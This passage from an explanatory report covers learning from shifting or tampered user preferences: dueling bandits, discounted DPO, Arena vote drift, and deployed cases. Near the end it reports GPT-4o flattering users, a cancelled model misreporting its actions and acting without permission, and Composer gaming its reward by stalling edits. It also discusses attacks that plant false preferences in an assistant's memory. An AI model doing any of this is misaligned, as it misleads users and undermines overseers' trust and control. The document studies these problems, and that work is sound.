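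*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removed the need to know the number of changes. It counts only changes of the Condorcet winner, the option that wins at least half the time against every other option. For S such changes over T rounds, regret is of order √(S × T), leaving out logarithms and the number of options.

The rates match, but V can be much smaller for comparisons than for ratings of the same answers. If a user becomes stricter and approval of both styles falls by 10 percentage points, that adds 0.1 to V for ratings, but the chance that a detailed answer beats a terse one may not change.

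### A safe option that comparisons can't reveal

With numerical rewards, a learner can do even better by reacting only to significant shifts, meaning those that leave no option safe to keep. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) proves that, for broad classes of preferences, a learner cannot get this improvement from comparisons.

The proof uses three options, which could be terse, medium and detailed answers. In each round, a coin flip puts the user in one of two moods.

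| Comparison | User wants brevity | User wants detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse beats medium | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Medium beats detailed | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Terse beats detailed | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Medium answers are safe because they trail the best style by only 0.1 points in either mood. Always writing them adds up to a regret of 100 over 100,000 rounds, so no significant shift ever occurs. Always writing terse answers adds up to about 25,000. But the learner can't find out which style is safe, because it doesn't see the mood and every comparison looks like a fair coin flip. The comparisons look exactly the same in another environment where terse and medium answers swap roles. Suk and Agarwal prove that every algorithm has regret of at least T/8 in some environment of this kind, or 12,500 over 100,000 rounds. The usual rate for an environment without significant shifts,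 √(KT), is about 550.

This doesn't contradict Saha and Gupta's rates. The user's mood changes in about half the rounds, so V is about 50,000, and at that value their formula exceeds the maximum possible loss.

Two conditions together restore the usual rate. Both assume that the user has a ranking of the options in each round, for example terse first, then medium, then detailed. This ranking may change between rounds.

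- Under strong stochastic transitivity, the margin of terse over detailed is at least as large as the margin of terse over medium and that of medium over detailed.
- Under the stochastic triangle inequality, the margin of terse over detailed is no larger than those two margins combined.

If terse beats medium 60% of the time and medium beats detailed 60% of the time, the two conditions together mean that terse must beat detailed between 60% and 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, which always satisfies both conditions, gives 69%.

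The coin-flip example violates the triangle inequality, because terse beats detailed by 50 points while the other two margins add up to 0.2 points. If the inequality held, medium would have to beat detailed at least 99.9% of the time when the user wants brevity. Medium would then win about 75% of its comparisons with detailed overall, and the learner would soon detect this.

When preferences satisfy both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm reaches the usual square-root rate in the number of significant shifts, up to a factor of log³(T), without knowing that number. Suk and Agarwal also construct a hard environment that satisfies the triangle inequality but not strong transitivity, so a learner needs both conditions.

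### Whether real votes satisfy the conditions

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.8 million of its votes. In votes between versions of the same language model, the log-odds of winning were 37% larger than Bradley-Terry predicted. The effect was weaker, but still clear, for models of different sizes from the same generation. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A likely explanation is that people judge near-copies on the few details in which they differ.

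A factor of 1.37 is enough to violate both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. Suppose a new version's score is 0.5 above its predecessor's and 0.6 above a rival's. It beats its predecessor 66.5% of the time but beats the rival, the weaker opponent, only 64.6% of the time, which violates strong transitivity. If the rival's score instead lies halfway between the two versions, 0.25 from each, the new version's margin over its predecessor is 16.5 points, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 12.4.

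These violations amount to a few points, compared with almost 50 in the impossibility proof. Bakshi and colleagues also found that models allowing cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, hardly improved predictions of new votes. So the guarantee may not apply to real votes, but there is little reason to expect losses near T/8. The effect may also not carry over to training, because Arena votes compare models across many prompts, while a reward model scores a single answer to a given prompt. Bakshi and colleagues call the extension to reward models a hypothesis.

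Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, offer a fallback condition that both examples with the rival satisfy. It requires only that one option do at least as well as every other option against each opponent. Under this condition, their algorithm adapts to an unknown number of changes, but it counts more changes as important and has a slower rate. For three options and 100,000 rounds without an important change, the rate is about 4,500 instead of 550.

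### Tracking the Borda winner

Another possible benchmark is the Borda winner, the option with the highest Borda score. An option's Borda score is its chance of beating an option drawn at random, itself included. Suppose terse answers beat both medium and detailed ones 51% of the time, while medium answers beat detailed ones 90% of the time. Terse is the Condorcet winner, but medium has the higher Borda score, 63% compared with 51%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same option wins by both measures. An advantage of the Borda winner is that it exists even when preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner.

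Finding the Borda winner takes more comparisons. The learner has to keep testing options against random opponents, including poor ones, whereas a learner looking for the Condorcet winner can concentrate on comparing good options with each other. Regret is therefore of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) even in a stable environment. Under drift, the optimal rate that Suk and Agarwal establish is

(KV)^(1/4) × T^(3/4) + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

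Their algorithm achieves it, up to logarithms, without knowing V and without any condition on the preferences.

The earlier block argument explains the exponent 3/4. A learner loses about K^(1/3) × Δ^(2/3) in a stable block of Δ rounds, so the largest gap it can overlook is about (K/Δ)^(1/3). Each new block uses up that much of the budget, which gives a shortest block of

Δ = K^(1/4) × (T/V)^(3/4)

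For three options, 100,000 rounds and V = 1, this is about 7,400 rounds, compared with 3,100 under the earlier rule. A learner that tracks the Borda winner should therefore remember more than twice as many rounds. The table compares the growth in T for V = 1, leaving out constants and the number of options.

| Rounds T | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,150 | 5,620 |
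| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 31,600 |

If V is fixed, halving the average loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds at the slower rate and eight times as many at the faster rate.

### Discounting comparisons in fine-tuning

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses which options to compare in each round and learns from the result. Developers of language models often train on a finished dataset instead, and the model has to suit people's preferences as they are at the end of the collection period. Son and colleagues designed non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO) for this case.

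Ordinary direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It takes an answer's reward to be β × ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer)), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the same probability for a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training then makes people's actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's contribution by a discount:

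loss = −Σ γ^age × ln σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the other answer)

Age is the number of time steps since the newest comparisons. At γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

For the theory, Son and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features and that the weights move a total distance of at most V over T time steps. They set

γ = 1 − √(V/(dT))

For n comparisons spread over all the time steps, the expected reward lost is at most of order d × V^(1/2) × n^(−1/4). Methods for stable preferences reach n^(−1/2). Ignoring the other factors, 10,000 comparisons give 0.1 at the slower rate and 0.01 at the faster one.

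This bound can't hold for every drift within the budget. If people's preferences reverse just after the last comparison, the dataset is the same as if nothing had changed, so no method can learn the new preferences from it, however large n is. The proof averages the effect of drift over the time steps, which understates the error a late change causes. The bound is more plausible for drift spread over the whole period.

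Son and colleagues' synthetic test has d = 8 features and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The weights are constant for 33 steps, rotate by a quarter turn over the next 33, then stay constant. The weight vector has length 2, so it travels 2 × π/2, or about 3.14. The rule gives γ = 0.94 and a memory of about 16 time steps, or 320 comparisons. Comparisons from before the end of the rotation then have about 11% of the total weight, compared with 66% in ordinary DPO.

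The exact value of γ mattered little in this test. The model ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, which corresponds to memories of 2 to 33 time steps, though lower values needed more training steps to reach the same accuracy. A sliding window was more sensitive to its length. It did best at around 33 steps, the length of the final stable period, and got worse once it included conflicting comparisons from the rotation.

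### Experiments on a language model

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, on datasets with simulated drift. In one, the preferred answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. In others, the reward model that supplied the labels changed at a certain time step, or the labels shifted gradually from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety. They measured how accurately the fine-tuned models predicted the final preferences on new pairs.

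| Drift | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradual, between countries | NS-DPO above 60%, ordinary DPO around 55% |
| Sudden, between reward models | NS-DPO ahead by up to 20 points |
| Gradual, from helpfulness to safety | NS-DPO ahead by more than 10 points |
| None | About equal |

The gaps were largest when most labels changed and the change came late. If the labels switch at step 81 of 100, 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95 they have about 65% of the weight. Adding the date to each prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend made no meaningful difference.

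The result without drift is encouraging for a designer who doesn't know whether preferences have changed. But discounting discards information. With γ = 0.95, a weighted average over 10,000 comparisons has about the same random error as a plain average over 3,900. That was apparently still enough in this test, but an assistant learning from one person may get only a few dozen comparisons, and discounting might leave it with too little information.

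The experiments don't test the rule for choosing γ. Son and colleagues used 0.95 for the opinion data and the switch between general reward models. For sudden changes from helpfulness to safety, they calculated γ from the time of the change, which a designer wouldn't normally know. Applying the rule to a language model would also require an estimate of V. With 4,000 features instead of eight and the same V, the memory would be about 360 time steps, so the model would hardly forget anything in a dataset of 100 steps.

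In all these tests, the final preferences were correct by definition. Son and colleagues acknowledge that they treat present preferences as the most important, and compare this to Carroll and colleagues' privileged-reward objective. If the last 20 time steps had contained tampered labels instead of new preferences, the same discounting would have given those labels 65% of the weight.

### Drift in real dated votes

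*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looks for drift in 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses only votes between models whose versions never changed. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or reject both answers as bad, and they learned the models' names only after voting.

For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The trend remained after controlling for the type and difficulty of prompts. A changing mix of voters doesn't fully explain it, because the same voters became harsher over time.

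The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, with an estimated change of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). Over the same period, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.91 points a month. Chen and colleagues explain this with a rising threshold of acceptability. Voters reject both answers when neither reaches the threshold, so a higher threshold leads to more rejections without changing which answer is better.

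A learner that relies on thumbs-ups could be misled by such a trend even if the best option stays the same. Suppose approval of every style falls by 1.9 points a month. A style the assistant last tried a year ago then has ratings 23 points too high by current standards, and the assistant may return to it for that reason alone. Forgetting the old ratings would help, but Chen and colleagues kept them and corrected for the trend. They used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, and subtracted this from each model's own results. The average trend in rejections fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Developers could do the same by regularly asking people to judge a fixed set of reference answers.

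The Arena data support a much longer memory for comparisons than NS-DPO used in its simulations. With two standard errors as the limit, the stronger model's share changed by at most about 0.26 points a month, or roughly 3 points a year. Heavy discounting would discard many old comparisons that were still accurate.

However, these are averages over many users and prompts, so opposite changes in individual tastes could cancel out. People might also come to prefer shorter answers without changing which model wins overall. In the kidney study, the same people made choices over about two weeks. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and found that two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but it suggests that a person's comparisons can drift even over short periods. Neither study tested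 whether discounting old comparisons improves a language model when the drift is real.

Discounting by age also assumes that people judged correctly at the time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* points out that the consequences of an answer may appear only later. A new comparison may therefore be less reliable than an old one that the person has since confirmed.

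## Whether a learner can tell real drift from corruption

Dynamic regret, like NS-DPO, usually treats the latest feedback as correct, so an assistant that quickly follows tampered ratings scores well while serving its user badly. Scoring the assistant on the user's genuine approval would fix the measure but wouldn't help the assistant, which still sees only the ratings.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

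A user's preference for terse answers could reverse for n rounds while the ratings stay honest, or the preference could stay the same while somebody swaps the ratings for those n rounds. Each style has the same chance of a thumbs-up in both cases, so the assistant receives the same kind of data in both, whatever it does.

Let p be the probability that the assistant writes a terse answer in one of these rounds. It depends only on past ratings and choices, so it is the same in both worlds. With a gap of 0.4 between the styles, the average losses in that round are

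0.4 × p if the taste has changed, and 0.4 × (1 − p) if the ratings are false.

The losses per round in the two worlds add up to 0.4 for every p. Over n rounds they add up to 0.4 × n, so every policy loses at least 0.2 × n in one of the worlds, or 2,000 thumbs-ups over 10,000 rounds. An assistant that flips a coin loses exactly 2,000 in each world, while one that follows the ratings at once loses nothing in one and 4,000 in the other.

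Neither more computing power nor experimenting with the two styles helps, because the argument applies to every way of choosing between them, even if the assistant knows the size, start and length of the change. A prior belief about how often such reversals come from tampering does help on average. If one in ten does, following the ratings loses an average of 400 thumbs-ups over the 10,000 rounds, and no policy can do better using the ratings alone.

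*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version. In its model, an agent moves between states, and an unknown corruption function may change the reward it observes in each one. If that function could be anything, then for every possible world there is another in which each true reward r is 1 − r but the observed rewards are the same. No agent can tell the two worlds apart, so every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

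Even when few states are corrupt, a learner may be unable to identify them. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupt and most states have a fairly high true reward. If any of ten states could be corrupt, even a Bayesian agent that allows for corruption can lose 0.9 reward per step in the long run, where rewards range from 0 to 1. It never finds out which states are corrupt, so it may settle on one of them.

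The two worlds often differ slightly in practice, for example in when or how the new feedback arrives. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study assistants that store notes about a user's preferences. A note might record a taste for detailed technical explanations when a new sentence asks for short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document that the assistant retrieved. For any rule that decides whether to accept such a change,

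rate of accepting false changes + rate of rejecting real ones ≥ 1 − D

where D is the total variation distance between real and false changes, as measured by the information the rule uses. D is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. If D is 0.3, a rule that rejects only 10% of real changes must accept at least 60% of false ones. Better algorithms can't get around this limit, but information that separates the two cases more clearly raises D.

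### How a burst counts under the two budgets

A designer can't separate drift from corruption by their budgets, V and C, because the two budgets measure different features of the same change. If somebody shifts an option's average by c for b rounds and then stops, this uses 2c of variation (c at the start and c at the end) and b × c of corruption.

| Alteration of 0.4 | Variation V | Corruption C |
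|---|---|---|
| In 100 single rounds, far apart | 80 | 40 |
| In one burst of 1,000 rounds | 0.8 | 400 |
| In the last 10,000 rounds | 0.4 | 4,000 |

The scattered alterations are the most serious and the long campaign the least serious when measured by V, and the order is reversed when measured by C. Knowing both budgets still doesn't let a learner tell drift from corruption, because the swap in the two-worlds example fits V = 0.8 and C = 4,000 under either interpretation. The unavoidable loss in that example is C/2.

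Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) point out in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* that corruption is a special case of a changing environment. If the true averages are fixed, false ratings with a total size of C create at most 2C of variation, so a learner designed for drift can handle them. The learner's guarantee is measured on the altered rewards, but measuring it on the unaltered ones adds at most another 2C to the bound.

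Treating corruption as drift gives a much weaker guarantee than necessary. According to Wei and colleagues, the drift bound becomes √T + C^(1/3) × T^(2/3), whereas the best bound for corruption is √T + C. With T = 100,000 rounds and total corruption C = 100, these are about 10,300 and 420, ignoring constants. The better bound assumes a fixed truth that the learner can return to once the false ratings stop, so it doesn't apply if people's tastes also change.

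Some corruption doesn't fit the usual model of drift. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) combines rewards that change over time with an attacker who sees the learner's choice before altering the feedback. Drift in the average rewards can't reproduce such an attack, because those averages don't depend on the learner's current choice. The paper measures regret using the uncorrupted rewards and assumes the learner knows C. An assistant's designer would have to get C from somewhere other than the ratings.

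### Why resistance equals delay

With a sliding window, the window length τ determines both how quickly the assistant follows real drift and how long a burst of corruption it can ignore. If the assistant again sees ratings for both styles in every round, and there is no noise, it follows a swap in the ratings only after τ/2 rounds, whether the swap is real or corrupted. It therefore ignores any corrupted burst of up to τ/2 rounds.

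If a burst lasts longer, the assistant switches τ/2 rounds after it begins and switches back τ/2 rounds after it ends, so it makes one wrong choice for each round of the burst. The table compares this with a real change of taste that lasts equally long and then reverses.

| Length of the episode | Window | Wrong choices if it is tampering | Wrong choices if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rounds | 200 | 0 | 90 |
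| 90 rounds | 2,000 | 0 | 90 |
| 900 rounds | 200 | 900 | 200 |
| 900 rounds | 2,000 | 0 | 900 |
| 5,000 rounds | 200 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 5,000 rounds | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

In every row, the wrong choices in the last two columns add up to at least the length of the episode, which follows from the two-worlds argument. Discounting has the same property, because the longest burst the assistant ignores lasts about 0.69/(1 − γ) rounds, and the assistant takes just as long to follow a real change.

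Change detection reacts faster, so it is less resistant to corruption. With the GLR test from the earlier example, about 45 false ratings after 1,000 honest ones are enough to trigger a restart, which discards the honest ratings.

A designer can still choose a window length sensibly if attacks have a limited length, say 1,000 rounds at most. A learner with a window of just over 2,000 rounds ignores all such attacks but responds to each lasting change about 1,000 rounds late, which loses 400 thumbs-ups. With a very short window, it loses up to 400 to each attack and almost nothing to each lasting change. If attacks last the full 1,000 rounds, the long window is better only when they are more common than lasting changes. An attacker who knows the window length can also continue the attack for longer.

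### Large alterations and robust averages

An attacker doesn't have to imitate an ordinary change of taste. If the honest ratings favor terse answers by g and the false ones favor detailed answers by h, the windowed averages cross after

τ × g/(g + h) altered rounds.

Suppose the user likes 60% of terse answers and 40% of detailed ones, and an attacker changes these figures to 10% and 90%. Then g is 0.2 and h is 0.8, so the assistant switches after a burst of τ/5 rounds, or 40 rounds if the window is 200. If the burst stops after 50 rounds, the assistant keeps choosing the wrong style until round 210, for a total of 170 wrong choices.

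The assistant can prevent this by clipping, which means dividing its window into blocks of ten rounds, calculating the lead of terse answers in each block, and counting any lead beyond 20 points in either direction as 20 in that direction. An altered lead of −80 points then counts as −20, and the attacker again needs half the window. Taking the median of the blocks has the same effect without requiring the designer to choose a limit. With either method, the assistant also takes τ/2 rounds to follow a real change of the same size, instead of τ/5.

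Limits on single values matter more when ratings have no natural maximum. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, give the example of a beekeeper who compares treatments by counting dead mites, where one counting error can be enormous. They use Huber's estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median that limits the influence of extreme values. Even so, corruption shrinks the gap between two options in their analysis to

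(1 − ε) × gap − 2ε × standard deviation

where ε is the share of corrupted rewards. For a gap of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49, this leaves 0.12 when ε is 20% and nothing when it is 30%. Basu and colleagues assume that ε is below one half and that corruption strikes at random, regardless of what happened before. A burst in which every rating is false violates both conditions.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that the share of false data can vary between rounds but never exceeds ε, which is again below one half. A small change is impossible to detect reliably, however long one waits, because the false data could produce or hide it. With ε = 5%, the smallest detectable change in the thumbs-up rate is about 9 percentage points, ignoring constants. A 40-point change after 10,000 rounds takes on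 the order of 90 rounds to detect with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and ε doesn't affect the delay for a change that large.

This model separates drift from corruption by assuming that most data in every round are honest, so a change in the majority of ratings must be real. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) notes that a change is unavoidably harder to locate when an attacker can cluster false data than when the attacker has to spread them out.

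Experiments often use scattered errors too. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests how well personal agents learn when 20% of ratings flip at random and, separately, when preferences change abruptly at round 250. Random flips at that rate would reduce the gap between terse and detailed answers from 40 points to 24 but wouldn't reverse their order. Success in both conditions therefore wouldn't show that an agent can tell a real reversal from a coordinated false one.

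### Using trusted ratings

The assistant can distinguish the two worlds if it can obtain some ratings that nobody could have altered. Forty such ratings, twenty for each style, would usually show whether the user's taste has reversed. Twenty of the rated answers would be in the wrong style, which would lose about eight thumbs-ups, compared with thousands lost in the two-worlds example.

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can check the true reward in a limited number of rounds. Without these checks, an attacker who sees each choice and its reward can make any learner whose regret over T rounds is of order log T fail, using only on the order of log T alterations. Checking on the order of log T rewards lets a learner restore its usual regret however much the attacker alters, and Rangi and colleagues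 prove that this many checks are necessary.

Their averages never change, so the learner can stop verifying once it has found the best option. Under drift, it has to continue. Suppose a share ρ of all ratings is trusted and the learner ignores the rest. A window of w rounds then contains only ρ × w usable ratings. Repeating the earlier balance between noise and stale feedback gives a memory length of

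(K/ρ)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

and a loss of order (KV/ρ)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For two options, 100,000 rounds and V = 1, trusting 1% of ratings raises the loss from about 2,700 to 12,600, leaving out constants. If 10% are trustworthy, it is about 5,800. These figures hold whatever an attacker does to the other ratings.

The learner can often do better by using the remaining ratings as an alarm. When they change, it requests trusted ratings and uses those to decide. It still needs some routine checks, because an attacker could hide a real change by making the ratings look unchanged.

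This division of labor has a parallel in statistics. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers datasets in which half or less of the data may be real. The real data alone can't identify the right answer, because the false data may support another answer equally well. A learner can either produce a short list of candidates or use a small amount of trusted information to choose one. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the trusted points can be far fewer than the quantities the learner must estimate. The best achievable error rates for combining trusted and untrusted data were still an open question.

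Trusted data also help developers notice tampering. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on comparisons with randomly swapped labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered one model's standard accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests could detect the corruption, but they required either a reference known to be clean or several separately trained models.

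However, a secure rating can still be wrong. If the user mistakes length for effort, a trusted click records the same mistake. Verification only protects the user's reports from being changed, so the designer still has to judge whether those reports reflect what serves the user.

### Comparing independent sources

The assistant can also compare the ratings it receives with other evidence, such as how often the user shortens an answer or asks for more detail. Tampering becomes more likely if only the ratings change, and real drift becomes more likely if all three point to the same change in preference.

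Everitt and colleagues describe when an agent can find the true rewards by comparing observations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a falsely high reward against. They consider agents that can also learn about a state's reward while in other states, for example through stories or a supervisor's evaluations. If observations are corrupt in at most q states, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the observations of each reward are correct.

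For q = 1, three sources are enough. This guarantee requires uncorrupted sources to agree exactly and true rewards to stay fixed. User behavior is noisier than this, and some sources respond late. For example, a monthly survey may reflect users' old tastes for weeks after the ratings have correctly changed.

The independence of feedback sources matters more than their number. If each of three sources has a separate 10% chance of being corrupt, at least two are corrupt about 3% of the time. If all three depend on one account that has a 10% chance of being hijacked, all three are corrupt 10% of the time. Shi and colleagues' bounds imply that adding sources averages out their noise but not a bias they share.

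### Asking the user

When the ratings change, the assistant could simply ask whether the user now prefers detailed answers. Hossain and colleagues calculate when this is worthwhile. Let e be the chance that the assistant would decide wrongly without asking, ε the chance that the answer is wrong, and κ the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. If the assistant acts on the answer it gets, it should ask when

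e > κ + ε

If a learner would decide wrongly 30% of the time, the answer it gets by asking is wrong 5% of the time, and asking adds 0.1 to the loss, then asking cuts the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.15. This assumes that wrong answers are equally likely whether the change is real or false. The paper's threat model also excludes attackers who can alter the answer.

Hossain and colleagues built CAPTURE, a system that asks when it is uncertain, up to about once in twelve interactions. It can also quarantine a new preference, storing it but not acting on it unless further evidence arrives within about two weeks. The researchers tested the system on simulated conversations containing both real and planted preference changes.

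| Method | Real changes followed | Successful attacks | Successful attacks adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | Not tested |
| Accept only what arrives from the user | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

When users unknowingly pasted an attacker's text into the conversation, 43.6% of attacks succeeded against filtering by source, compared with 17.5% against CAPTURE. But once attackers adapted to CAPTURE, it was no longer clearly safer than the filter, although it still followed more of the real changes. These results are evidence that a system can improve on both kinds of error at once. They come mostly from synthetic conversations, so the percentages may be quite different in real use.

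The wording of the question matters too. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these cases. A user may therefore well confirm a tampered record if an assistant shows it and asks whether it is correct. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such false feedback influenced people's later choices, so a leading question could turn corruption into real drift. It is safer to show both answers again and ask for a new choice without mentioning the recorded one.

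### Trying a change that can be undone

A cautious assistant can't tell real drift from corruption just by switching to detailed answers for a while and switching back if they don't work. The two-worlds argument applies to any sequence of trials, and if an attacker controls the ratings, the detailed answers will appear to succeed.

A trial is informative if it has an outcome that the attacker can't alter. For a coding assistant, that might be whether the user's program passes its tests. The assistant should decide in advance what result would justify keeping the change, and it should go back to the old behavior if the result is unclear. A trial of twenty detailed answers loses about eight thumbs-up ratings if the user still prefers terse ones. Continuing until the ratings improve could lose far more, because an attacker can decide when they improve.

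The trial must also not change the user's preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob came to approve of conspiracy theories after a single exposure, so his approval at the end of a trial would be a result of the trial rather than evidence of what he wanted before it.

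## What happened when deployed models adapted quickly to user feedback

Theorems and simulated users give little idea of what happens when a real product adapts quickly to feedback, but OpenAI and Cursor have both published accounts from their own products. OpenAI describes an update, trained partly on users' ratings, that made ChatGPT flatter people. Cursor describes Composer, its coding model, which it retrains on users' behavior up to several times a day.

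### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tunes the models in ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

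OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old reward scores a candid answer 0.25 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.1 toward flattery. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.15 ahead, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. All three together put the flattering answer 0.05 ahead, so training favors flattery.

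OpenAI had changed the training signal, but users' preferences had not drifted. Its account does mention that many more people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. That made flattery more dangerous, because the new version also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The episode therefore counts as corruption by a faulty signal, even if all the user feedback was sincere.

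Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

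The A/B test couldn't settle the matter because it relied partly on the kind of clicks that had trained the update. A bigger test would have reduced the noise in those clicks but not their bias toward flattery. The clicks may also come from an unrepresentative group of users. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) reports that the industry's feedback tools are often hard to find and unclearly worded.

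A longer test might have been more informative. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives two reasons early results can mislead. Users may need time to discover what a new model does well, and a model can raise its score by leading people to send prompts it handles better, without improving on any given prompt.

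OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company needed three days to recognize the problem and about five to remove the update, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollback couldn't undo what users had decided or come to believe in the meantime.

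Afterward, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence for them is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It planned to have volunteers try some new versions before release.

Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI has since cancelled the release of a model planned for October 2026 because of its behavior. The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

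### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor first trained on live user behavior with Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

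0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, rejections fell by about 30%.

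Composer does longer jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. In the post on Composer from March 2026, Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
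4. It runs automated tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases the new version.

Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the company looks for signs that users were happy or unhappy with a particular output.

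In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give the baselines, the number of users or the length of the tests, so it's hard to judge how large or lasting these gains are. Cursor also has a commercial interest in presenting the method as a success. It sells access to Composer, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has since acquired Cursor and trained the Grok 4.5 model alongside it. The post's account of what went wrong is more credible, since it doesn't help sell the product.

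### Two ways to avoid a bad score

In both failures the post describes, Composer avoided a negative reward. It habitually issued broken commands, as described earlier, which Cursor had been leaving out of the training data. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

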